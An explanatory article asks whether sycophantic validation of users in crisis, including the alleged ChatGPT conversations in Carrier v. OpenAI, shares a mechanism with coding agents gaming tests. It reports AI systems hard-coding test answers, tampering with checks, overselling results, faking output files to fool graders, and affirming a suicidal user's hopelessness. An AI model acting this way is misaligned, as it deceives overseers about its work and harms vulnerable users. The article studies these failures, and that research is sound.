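# Validating users in crisis and gaming tests in coding agents: how far the two behaviours differ

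## What are the two behaviours, and why are they said to share a mechanism?

Crisis validation and test-gaming are misbehaviours of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In crisis validation, a chatbot affirms a distressed user's harmful belief, hopelessness or plan. This differs from acknowledging the person's feelings, which good counsellors also do. In test-gaming, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software largely on its own) produces code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

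Several researchers and commentators explain both behaviours by one mechanism, in which training teaches a model to win the judge's approval instead of doing what people wanted. The behaviours look unrelated, since validating users in crisis happens in private conversation with somebody in despair, while gaming tests usually wastes some of a programmer's time. Whether the explanation is right affects how developers should repair each fault, and whether a chatbot's failures with people in crisis are evidence about AI agents in general.

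### A conversation and a function

Alice Carrier's death is an alleged case of crisis validation. She was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 11 June 2026. The claims in the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), are allegations and rest on chat logs that the family's lawyers selected.

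By the lawyers' account, Alice began with ordinary technical questions in November 2023. In March 2024 she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts. The lawyers accept that ChatGPT responded appropriately by pointing her to people she trusted, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan, and they describe appropriate replies through the rest of 2024 as well. But in logs from the summer of 2025, when GPT-4o, the model she was then using, again suggested a crisis line, Alice objected that such lines were useless. The model withdrew the suggestion, adopted her criticism, and said that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". When she wrote that she saw no other way out of her pain, it answered that it would probably feel as she did. The same logs contain a refusal to help her die and, on the evening before her death, a crisis number. The lawyers object to how quickly the model dropped safe advice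 when she pushed back.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Her mother's lawyers said 18 similar suits over suicides and suicide attempts were already in a coordinated California proceeding.

In a made-up example of gaming tests, a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers, and supplies three tests checking that IV gives 4, XII gives 12 and XC gives 90. An honest solution would add up the letters' values, subtracting a letter's value when a larger one follows it. The agent instead writes three lines, each returning the expected answer for one of the tested numerals. All three tests pass, but the function returns nothing for VII because it has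 no general rule for converting numerals.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects real cases in which agents hard-coded the answers to the tests that checked their work, or tampered with the tests themselves.

### How a model learns from scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then have it produce many answers, score each one, and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In this second stage, called reinforcement learning, the developers' intentions affect the model only through the scores.

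For some tasks, a program called an automated verifier can do the scoring. The most common kind is a suite of unit tests, small checks that each compare a function's output with the expected one. The three Roman-numeral tests are an automated verifier, and the fake converter passes all three.

No program can mark a conversation about grief that way, so developers ask people to compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. They then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Usually, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, it can score answers that no person has rated. The developers then train the chatbot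 to raise its average score, minus a penalty that grows as its answers move away from those of the model they started with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reward models can pick up quirks and pass them on to the models they train. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation that a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures, so the models learned to mention them. Sycophancy, a model's excessive tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of sound judgment, can arise in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes how raters may prefer answers that affirm their own views, how the reward model inherits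 that preference, and how training then amplifies it.

Some models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers often call chain of thought. It matters to this dispute because it sometimes contains a plan to cheat. Rogero reprints passages from OpenAI models in training, including one in which the model works out that the tests only check a return value and concludes "Let's hack". Written reasoning is an imperfect record, though. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models relied on hints in a question without mentioning them in their reasoning.

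### The argument for one mechanism

The argument starts from the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure. Rogero writes that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests for working code. Wang and colleagues define the gap as Δ = r − s, where r is the true worth of an answer, which nobody can measure directly, and s is the score used in training. In their account, reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers that raise s while r falls. Put simply, the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. For the fake converter, s is three out of three and r is close to zero.

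Training then strengthens any behaviour that scores well, regardless of how it earned the score. In one experiment that Rogero cites, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research gave the model o3 assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then tested it in cases where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

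Bad answers can score well because a score leaves out information. Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis is that an evaluator reduces a rich human judgment to a single number, so quite different behaviours get the same score and training drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. For example, a working Roman-numeral converter and a fake one can both pass three tests out of three, and a reply that helps a desperate person may get the same thumbs-up as one that only soothes them.

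Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, applies this reasoning to chatbots. Meyer, Nguyen, Edelson and Mayer argue that when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the system learned to please users immediately instead of helping them, which they call reward hacking. They tie sycophancy to users whom ChatGPT reportedly encouraged to stop taking psychiatric medication, and to a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who died after charging at police. They rely on press reports for the cases and on OpenAI's own account for the training. Linking that training to such cases also requires assuming that ordinary training on human approval has a similar effect, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days and the gravest exchanges in the Carrier logs date from June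 and July 2025.

The last step in the argument is that a model that has learned to chase scores in one setting may also chase them in others. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that a training environment which rewards cheating will teach cheating in general. Wang and colleagues call this carry-over "portable proxy optimization" and cite experiments as evidence. In one, Taylor and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes reward hacking, and the models then found new hacks in new environments. In another, at Anthropic, training that began with simpler gaming, including sycophancy, made later reward tampering more likely. Wang and colleagues add that the spread to broader misbehaviour appears "in some cases".

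Other writers group the two behaviours together with less theory. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes faked coding tests and users driven to delusion or suicide in the same list of failures. The term "reward hacking" also appears in a study of emotional ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which raises the question of which users are more susceptible to "social reward hacking".

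### Three strengths of the claim

"The same mechanism" can mean three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The weakest is *same description*, meaning that both behaviours fit the pattern of scoring well on a flawed measure. This is easy to grant because so many other cases fit the pattern too. Rogero's examples include a simulated boat that circled collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a medical system that was meant to learn the signs of pneumonia but learned to identify scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates. Nobody would take the medical system as evidence about how a chatbot treats a suicidal user. The description covers the boat, the scans, the goblins and Alice Carrier's conversations, but it gives little ground for predicting one from another.

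The Carrier family's lawyers have the most reason to resist even this limited claim of a shared mechanism. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, but the lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately built GPT-4o to flatter users and hold their attention, and that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". If that is true, the flattery was not reward hacking. A defender of the one-mechanism view can reply that nobody at OpenAI wanted the conversations that followed, so engagement was itself a poor measure of what the company wanted. That reply seems fair, but it attributes much of the behaviour to the company's choice of what to measure rather than to the model.

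The middle claim, *same training cause*, is that the same kind of training pressure produces both behaviours. Wang and colleagues hold this view. They argue that RLHF and training on automated verifiers get their scores from different sources but share the important flaw of reducing what people want to something simpler. A critic can accept the common description and still object that the pressures differ in kind. A reward model fitted to people's tastes pushes towards agreeable prose, while a test suite pushes towards code that returns the right values, so the critic can ask why either should teach the behaviour that the other does.

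One answer is that coding agents are trained on both signals. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* describes software work in training as scored largely on whether the tests pass and whether a model trained on human preferences rates the output highly. If so, a coding agent also learns under pressure to please. Rogero reports supporting evidence from Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour. Transluce examined real coding sessions and found agents overselling, that is, misreporting to users how well the task had gone. This makes the coding case more like the chatbot case, but it does not show that passing tests has any effect on how a chatbot answers someone in despair.

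The strongest claim, *same disposition*, is that one learned tendency inside the model produces both behaviours. Wang and colleagues come close to it when they treat isolated hacks as instances of a general strategy of finding where the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the task. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt speculates more cautiously about "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to appear to have done well across many domains. He suspects that a jumble of motivations that happened to work in training drives much of the behaviour, and does not think that coherent misaligned goals lie behind it. His idea extends to a case like Carrier's only if agreeing with a suicidal user counts, for the model, as a way of appearing to succeed.

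A critic can accept that the two behaviours have the same training cause and still doubt that they come from the same disposition, because one training process can produce many separate habits. The same kind of pressure that may have led models to agree with people also led them to talk about goblins and gremlins, and no one supposes that a single inner tendency explains both gremlins and hard-coding answers to tests.

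Research on sycophancy gives further reason to doubt a shared mechanism. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and describes a family of behaviours whose boundaries are disputed. It cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that agreeing with a user and praising a user are separable inside models, so researchers can turn one up or down without the other. This makes it less likely that a single tendency produces both agreement and fake numeral converters, though separable behaviours can still depend on something they share. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that abandon a correct answer to side with a user's error, and only 11 covered models that openly endorse a user's emotions, warranted or not. Much of what researchers know about sycophancy therefore concerns models giving in on facts, and the one-mechanism argument extends it to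 how models respond to despair.

Wang and colleagues classify both behaviours as reward hacking, but place them at opposite ends of a four-level scale based on what the model exploits. Sycophancy is at the lowest level, where the model exploits surface features that happen to please. Rewriting tests is at the highest, where an agent alters the system that checks it. Wang and colleagues see an escalation from one to the other as models grow more capable, but a sceptic will put more weight on the distance between them.

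### What follows for repairs and for AI agents

Anyone who thinks the same disposition underlies both behaviours will expect piecemeal repairs to disappoint, because a model stopped from cheating on one test will exploit another weak judge. On this view, developers have to change how they build scores and how hard they train models against them, and an improvement in one setting should show up in others. The Georgetown paper likewise warns that there is no single or quick fix, since sycophancy comes from training data, context and prompts acting together.

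Someone who rejects the link will treat the two faults separately. For code, the remedy is better tests. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce reward hacking, and a single hidden check on VII would expose the fake converter. For crises, the remedy is a different kind of safeguard. Kristie Carrier wants a court to require ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically and to display warnings, neither of which would stop an agent from hard-coding an answer. Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* presents such measures as the minimum.

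Rogero reports a result that fits both readings. Anthropic found that a model which learned to reward hack became far more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. RLHF then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A critic can take this to mean that chat and agentic work respond to training separately, so a lesson about one need not hold for the other. Defenders of one mechanism can say that the tendency survived and only stopped appearing in chat. Settling the question would require checking whether the model's inner workings changed or only its outward behaviour, which cannot be determined from a score on chat behaviour.

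The same disagreement affects what people conclude about AI agents from crisis cases. If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* argues that chatbots show no grand strategy of producing delusion but do show local behaviours that push towards it, even where lasting harm is clearly likely. On that reading, a conversation like Alice Carrier's is an early example of a tendency that would also operate in systems with more power. A related worry, raised at Georgetown, is that a sycophantic agent might serve its user's interests by illegal or harmful means. A critic who accepts only that the two behaviours fit a common description would not draw these conclusions. For that critic, a chatbot's failure with a person in crisis is grave evidence about chat products and how companies train and deploy them, but finding out whether agents cheat requires studying agents.

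Critics point to several differences between the two behaviours. Different writers raise different ones, often for their own purposes, and no single published text seems to cover them all. A coding agent gets past a check, whereas a chatbot talking to someone in crisis gives that person what they seem to want. Some coding agents write out their plan to cheat, but GPT-4o answered Alice Carrier without producing any written reasoning. Programmers agree on what a converter should return for VII, while Ye and colleagues note that emotional conversations often have no agreed right answer. A coding agent finishes the fake converter within a single task, whereas the change that the Carrier lawyers describe took more than a year.

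## Is pleasing a person the same as fooling a test?

The fake converter got its marks from a fixed program that doesn't check everything it should. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an affirming answer, by contrast, has read the whole answer, understood it and liked it. Critics of the one-mechanism view can start from this difference.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes almost the same distinction, although it aims to explain sycophancy, not to settle this dispute. According to the paper, when unit tests or a proof checker supply the score, a score that favours bad output points to a mistake in the specification, because a correct checker would tell good output from bad. When the score comes from human preferences, a score that favours agreement reflects statistical patterns in what the raters liked. So a programmer can get rid of the fake converter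 by writing a better test, but a developer who models people's preferences more accurately will also capture their preference for agreement more accurately.

### Would the judge take the mark back?

Suppose the judge could see everything the model did. If the judge would then withdraw the mark, the model fooled the judge. Otherwise, the model pleased the judge, whether or not the answer did any good.

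A test suite cannot withdraw a pass, so in the coding case we have to ask whether the programmer behind it would. Anyone who opened the fake converter and found three stored answers would reject all three passes. In a conversation, the user has already seen nearly everything the model did, because nearly all of it is in the answer. Someone who asks whether they were right to walk out on a friend, reads that they were, and clicks the thumbs-up has nothing more to discover in the reply. By this criterion, only the agent fooled its judge. The chatbot's answer may still be terrible, but then the mistake was letting the user judge it.

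### How people rate affirming answers

The critics' reading requires that people prefer such answers, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advice-givers did. On Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

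They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum where the forum had ruled against the writer and GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read either an affirming reply or one that agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

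| Effect of affirming replies, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

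The replies that made people less inclined to apologise were also rated 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and they increased trust in the model. Neither the tone nor the stated source of a reply changed how much it swayed people's judgment of the quarrel.

This carries over to a crisis only to a limited extent. The live chat used fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. Each participant rated a single reply or conversation rather than choosing between two. There was no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

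Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to the cases at issue by studying real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. In some of the worst examples, Claude endorsed users' stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Severe cases of each type turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more harmful reply. Sharma and colleagues say that this may reflect a weakness in short-term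 ratings or "a robust human desire to defer". The second explanation would support the critics' case.

A defender of the one-mechanism view can object that these raters lacked relevant information. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the affirming model was instructed to find participants justified whatever they described, and participants learned of the set-up only after giving their ratings. People called this model "objective" and "fair", and such remarks were about as common for it as for the critical model, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

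Telling users what they want to hear is more like the fake converter than it first appears. The converter gives the correct answer for IV, but it is fake because it does not work out the numeral. The programmer can find this out by reading the code and seeing what would happen with VII. A verdict of "you were right" has the same defect if the model would have given it to anybody, but a user cannot tell this from one reply. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people's preferences may shift once sycophancy is visible, much as people stop trusting a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they did not test this. Deployed models are also less mechanical than the one in the live chat. If a model sides with the wrongdoer half the time, its verdict still carries some information, though less than the user probably assumes.

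### Regretful users and misled raters

Some users like an answer when they get it but would object to it a week later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an artificial shop to study this in *RLHS*. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products met it. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of each conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. During training, both sets of ratings came from a larger language model instead of people.

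Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each try one of the two chatbots. The chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but 2.65 once customers found out whether the product met their requirement. The chatbot that had learned from hindsight scored 3.69 and 3.71 at the same two points. Sixty-four per cent of the first chatbot's customers regretted their decision, compared with 23 per cent of the second's.

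The disappointed customers withdrew the mark, so by the criterion the chatbot fooled them. The information they lacked made the difference, not the passage of time. The chatbot had the table of features all along, and in one example it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A customer who had seen the table would have marked it down immediately. In Sharma and colleagues' data, by contrast, some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Claude had not hidden anything from them that would have changed their first rating. They had seen the whole text and later wished they had written their own, so it is hard to call that fooling a judge.

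Validating a user in crisis can amount to fooling a test or only to pleasing a person. According to Liang and colleagues, a rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the answer can change that expectation. The alleged remark to Alice Carrier that calling a crisis line could "feel downright dangerous" is partly a prediction. Someone who agrees with it can't yet know whether it is true, and might withdraw their approval after a good call. Telling a person that their pain is unbearable makes no prediction that a later event could correct.

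The same question arises with paid raters, who judge answers to other people's messages and do not live with the results. Shapira and colleagues give two reasons a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. The rater may find it kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and reward the answer for matching it. The first rater would keep the mark after learning all the facts, whereas the second would withdraw it, as the programmer does. Sycophancy that comes from mistaken raters is therefore much more like test-gaming than the critics allow.

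Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if mistaken raters matter a great deal, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the message and rates the reply, since that person's misconceptions affect both. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave two accounts of how that button helped to produce an unusually sycophantic model. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says briefly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that GPT-4o drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

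OpenAI scores a model's answers in training on several signals, each with its own weight. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. One was a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

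The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what that signal was. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease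 and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had flattered people and had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

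Critics and defenders can both use this episode. Critics can point out that the users in the live comparison were not tricked. They liked the model, and the new signal recorded what users like. Defenders can point out that OpenAI's own rules discourage sycophancy, so the model had scored well in a way its designers did not intend, and that OpenAI withdrew it within three days of the full release.

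The disagreement is about who the judge is. In the Roman-numeral case, the programmer wrote the tests and also wants the function, so only one person's verdict could matter. With ChatGPT, the users rate the responses and the company sets the aim. The model pleased many users but failed the company, and the criterion gives opposite results depending on which of them sees everything. The users also disagreed among themselves. OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, so the kind of evidence that had supported the update may also have helped to end it.

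### When does training raise agreement?

OpenAI's explanation is a judgment about one update, made after the fact. Shapira and colleagues work out the general condition under which training on a reward model makes a chatbot more agreeable. They consider a message in which the user reveals a false belief, and they sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The condition uses these quantities:

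- p₁ is the chance that the model agrees before this stage of training, and p₀ = 1 − p₁ is the chance that it corrects the user.
- r is the score that the reward model gives an answer.
- β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes towards high scores compared with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0 nothing changes.
- m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers that the starting model would give, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

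In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. High-scoring answers gain at the expense of low-scoring ones, and the new chance of agreement is

p₁m₁ / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀).

This is larger than p₁ exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When the pressure is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

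Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, every agreeing answer scores 2 and every correcting answer scores 1. At β = 1, m₁ is e², or about 7.39, and m₀ is e, or about 2.72. The chance of agreement becomes 0.3 × 7.39 divided by (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72), which is 54 per cent. At β = 2 it is 76 per cent. If the scores were swapped, agreement would fall to 14 per cent at β = 1 and 5 per cent at β = 2. A one-point lead in the reward model corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 73 per cent of the time, so a moderate preference among raters can make agreement the model's usual response. The result also depends on the starting rate, since a model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time at β = 1.

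In this example the critics seem to be right, since training has amplified something that raters liked. But training can also amplify agreement when agreeing answers score worse on average. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, that nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and that the remaining one in ten scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5. At a weak pressure of β = 0.2, agreement slips from 30 to 29 per cent, but at β = 1 it jumps to 71 per cent, because stronger pressure gives far more weight to the few answers that score 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction can reverse in this way as the pressure grows. Training has then found the few flattering answers that score exceptionally well, which is much closer to what the coding agent did, although we can't tell from the scores whether raters really liked those answers or the reward model scored them wrongly.

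Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, with lines such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

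These were trivia questions with known answers, so the result is little direct evidence of how reward models score replies to despair. On most questions the reward model favoured the correction, so a preference for agreement is common but far from universal. The theory still gives the critics a strong argument, because it shows that agreement can rise even when the reward model has unlimited data and no errors of fit. A perfect model of raters' preferences would therefore leave this sycophancy in place, whereas a perfect test suite would rule out the fake converter.

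### The judge in training is a program too

Defenders of the comparison can answer that contrasting a program with a person misdescribes the training. A reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and like a test suite it is automated and has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as exploiting one of them, the reward model's difficulty in telling real helpfulness from mere agreement. Users who clicked the thumbs-up before April 2025 had rated old answers, and OpenAI was using their clicks to score new ones. That must have required some extrapolation, which can go wrong.

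*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence that automated judges of open-ended answers have such gaps. It studies training in which a language model marks medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. It compares a weaker judge, which matched the majority verdict of a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, with a stronger one that matched it 92 per cent of the time. With the weaker judge, the training score diverged from the panel's score as the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's errors. With the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close together, but 15 to 28 per cent of the points it newly awarded during training were wrong. A judge like this is somewhere between a unit test and a person, which makes it harder to maintain that the two behaviours face wholly different kinds of judge.

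Reward models do have gaps, but that does not answer the critics' point that sycophancy can arise without them. The defenders can fairly claim that real training mixes the two sources, and that nobody can tell from a sycophantic answer alone which one produced it. Even the repair that Shapira and colleagues propose, subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, requires another imperfect judge, a program that detects agreement. They warn that this detector would be noisy, and that training against it could teach the model to exploit its errors.

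### Nobody is marking the conversation

Another reply is that both behaviours are habits carried over from training. Scores shape a model during training, but scoring has usually stopped once the model is in use. A chatbot then gains no score by agreeing with a despairing user, and a coding agent gains none by writing a fake converter for a customer.

If so, whether the user likes the answer matters less than the critics suppose. The habit of affirming comes from earlier ratings, mostly other people's ratings of other conversations, and the model may affirm a user who would have preferred an argument. Whether the model fooled or pleased its judge then depends on the training that formed the habit.

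Critics can accept all this and still argue that the two habits work differently. Earlier work often describes sycophancy as "social reward hacking", according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), but that paper offers a plainer explanation for cases in which a model gives way on facts. Models have to take account of what users tell them, and a sycophantic model may give the user's position too much weight. This habit doesn't depend on anyone judging the answer, and it is useful in moderation. The fake converter is harder to explain as an excess of something useful, because its three stored answers make sense only as a response to those three tests.

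## Does the model know that it is doing wrong?

A coding agent that hard-codes the answers to three tests seems to understand what it is doing, and some agents say so in their reasoning beforehand. The logs of GPT-4o's conversations with Alice Carrier contain nothing similar. A critic can conclude that the coding agent breaks a rule it understands while the chatbot fails to notice the harm, so the two failures need separate explanations. Defenders of the one-mechanism view reply that the chatbot also knows it is doing wrong. Both arguments depend on the word "know", which can mean three different things.

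### Three senses of "knowing"

- *Rule knowledge*: the model can state the rule when somebody asks. Asked whether storing the answers to three tests counts as writing a numeral converter, it says no.
- *Recognition*: the model registers, during the task or conversation itself, that the rule applies to what it is about to do.
- *Admission*: the model recognises this, says so in its written reasoning or its answer, and goes ahead anyway.

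These concern what the model writes, how it behaves and what information its internal states contain. None of them requires the model to be conscious.

Knowledge of the rule is easy to find, since most recent chatbots will explain, if asked, why nobody should encourage a suicidal person's hopelessness. Recognition that it is breaking the rule is harder to observe because it happens inside the model. An admission appears in the model's output, but a model can recognise something without writing about it, so a missing admission is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise what it was doing.

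In a crisis, recognition also has two parts. The model has to recognise that the user is in danger or deluded, and that the reply it is about to give would make matters worse. It could notice the danger and still see nothing wrong with its reply. Better detection of the warning signs would help a chatbot that misses them, but not one that notices them and gives the harmful reply anyway.

### What coding agents write before they cheat

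Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in text versions of games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and counted how often models used them. Each model could explore a mock file system, which in some games held a hidden file with the solution and in others held the game's source code with a bug in it. A program recorded every use of a planted exploit, so the researchers did not have to guess from a model's behaviour whether it had cheated. Across 21 games, 12 models used an exploit in 17 per cent of runs on average, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

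Some models write in their reasoning that an exploit is cheating or breaks the rules. In one Wordle game, a bug filled out any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. A model with only two guesses called this "a cheat mechanism" and decided to use it. OpenAI's o3, moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi, wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-guess trick because it would break the rules, but then searched for where the program stored the secret word.

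Roth and colleagues take such passages as evidence that the models cheat deliberately, but they chose the passages as illustrations and do not report how often models wrote similar ones. They add that a model that had cheated once in a series of Wordle games almost always cheated again, which is hard to explain by chance. However, the standard instructions told each model that it could use the file system, without saying which files were off limits. A model that opened the solution file may not have seen this as cheating, and Roth and colleagues accept that some may have opened files out of curiosity.

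The experiment with stricter instructions partly avoids this problem. When the prompt forbade hacks and unintended behaviour, five models cheated less but still cheated sometimes. Because the prompt stated the rule, a model that exploited a bug either didn't recognise that the rule covered it or recognised this and exploited it anyway.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They then made a light check for cheating on a standard benchmark and found two cases that bear on whether a model knows it is doing wrong. In one, their nine-billion-parameter model had to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it imported the key from the cipher's own code. It wrote in its reasoning that this solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix it. It then noted that the task did not prohibit reading the key, and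 submitted the solution unchanged.

In the other case, the agent accidentally deleted the invoices and other documents it was supposed to process. It made placeholder files with the same names and typed in the results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". Both attempts scored zero, and reward hacking requires a high score, but the attempt is what matters here.

In the coding evidence, the agent in the cipher case came closest to admitting wrongdoing, but by the time it submitted, it had found an interpretation of the task that allowed the shortcut. The agent with the missing documents never called its conduct cheating. It described it as a pragmatic decision, though it had written that it could not complete the task properly without the originals.

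### How often they write it

The best available evidence for a rate comes from a single model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used 103 recorded runs of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on programming tasks whose tests require two different outputs for the same input. No honest program can pass all of these tests, but the model passed in 42 of the runs by cheating. One way to cheat is to write a function that counts its own calls and changes its answer on the second.

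A second AI model labelled the text of each run, roughly sentence by sentence, as hacking or not. Meek and colleagues built their tools from 24 of the 42 cheating runs. Of these 24, 19 had at least one sentence of reasoning labelled as hacking, and five had none.

About four in five cheating runs are labelled as showing the cheat in the written reasoning, but the label also covers sentences that only discuss a hack, including some in which the model rejects it. Meek and colleagues therefore kept only sentences in which the model commits to the hack. They also dropped examples too long for their training method. After both steps, 13 of the 24 runs still had at least one sentence. If the labels are correct, the model wrote down a commitment to cheat in 13 to 19 of the 24 runs, or 54 to 79 per cent.

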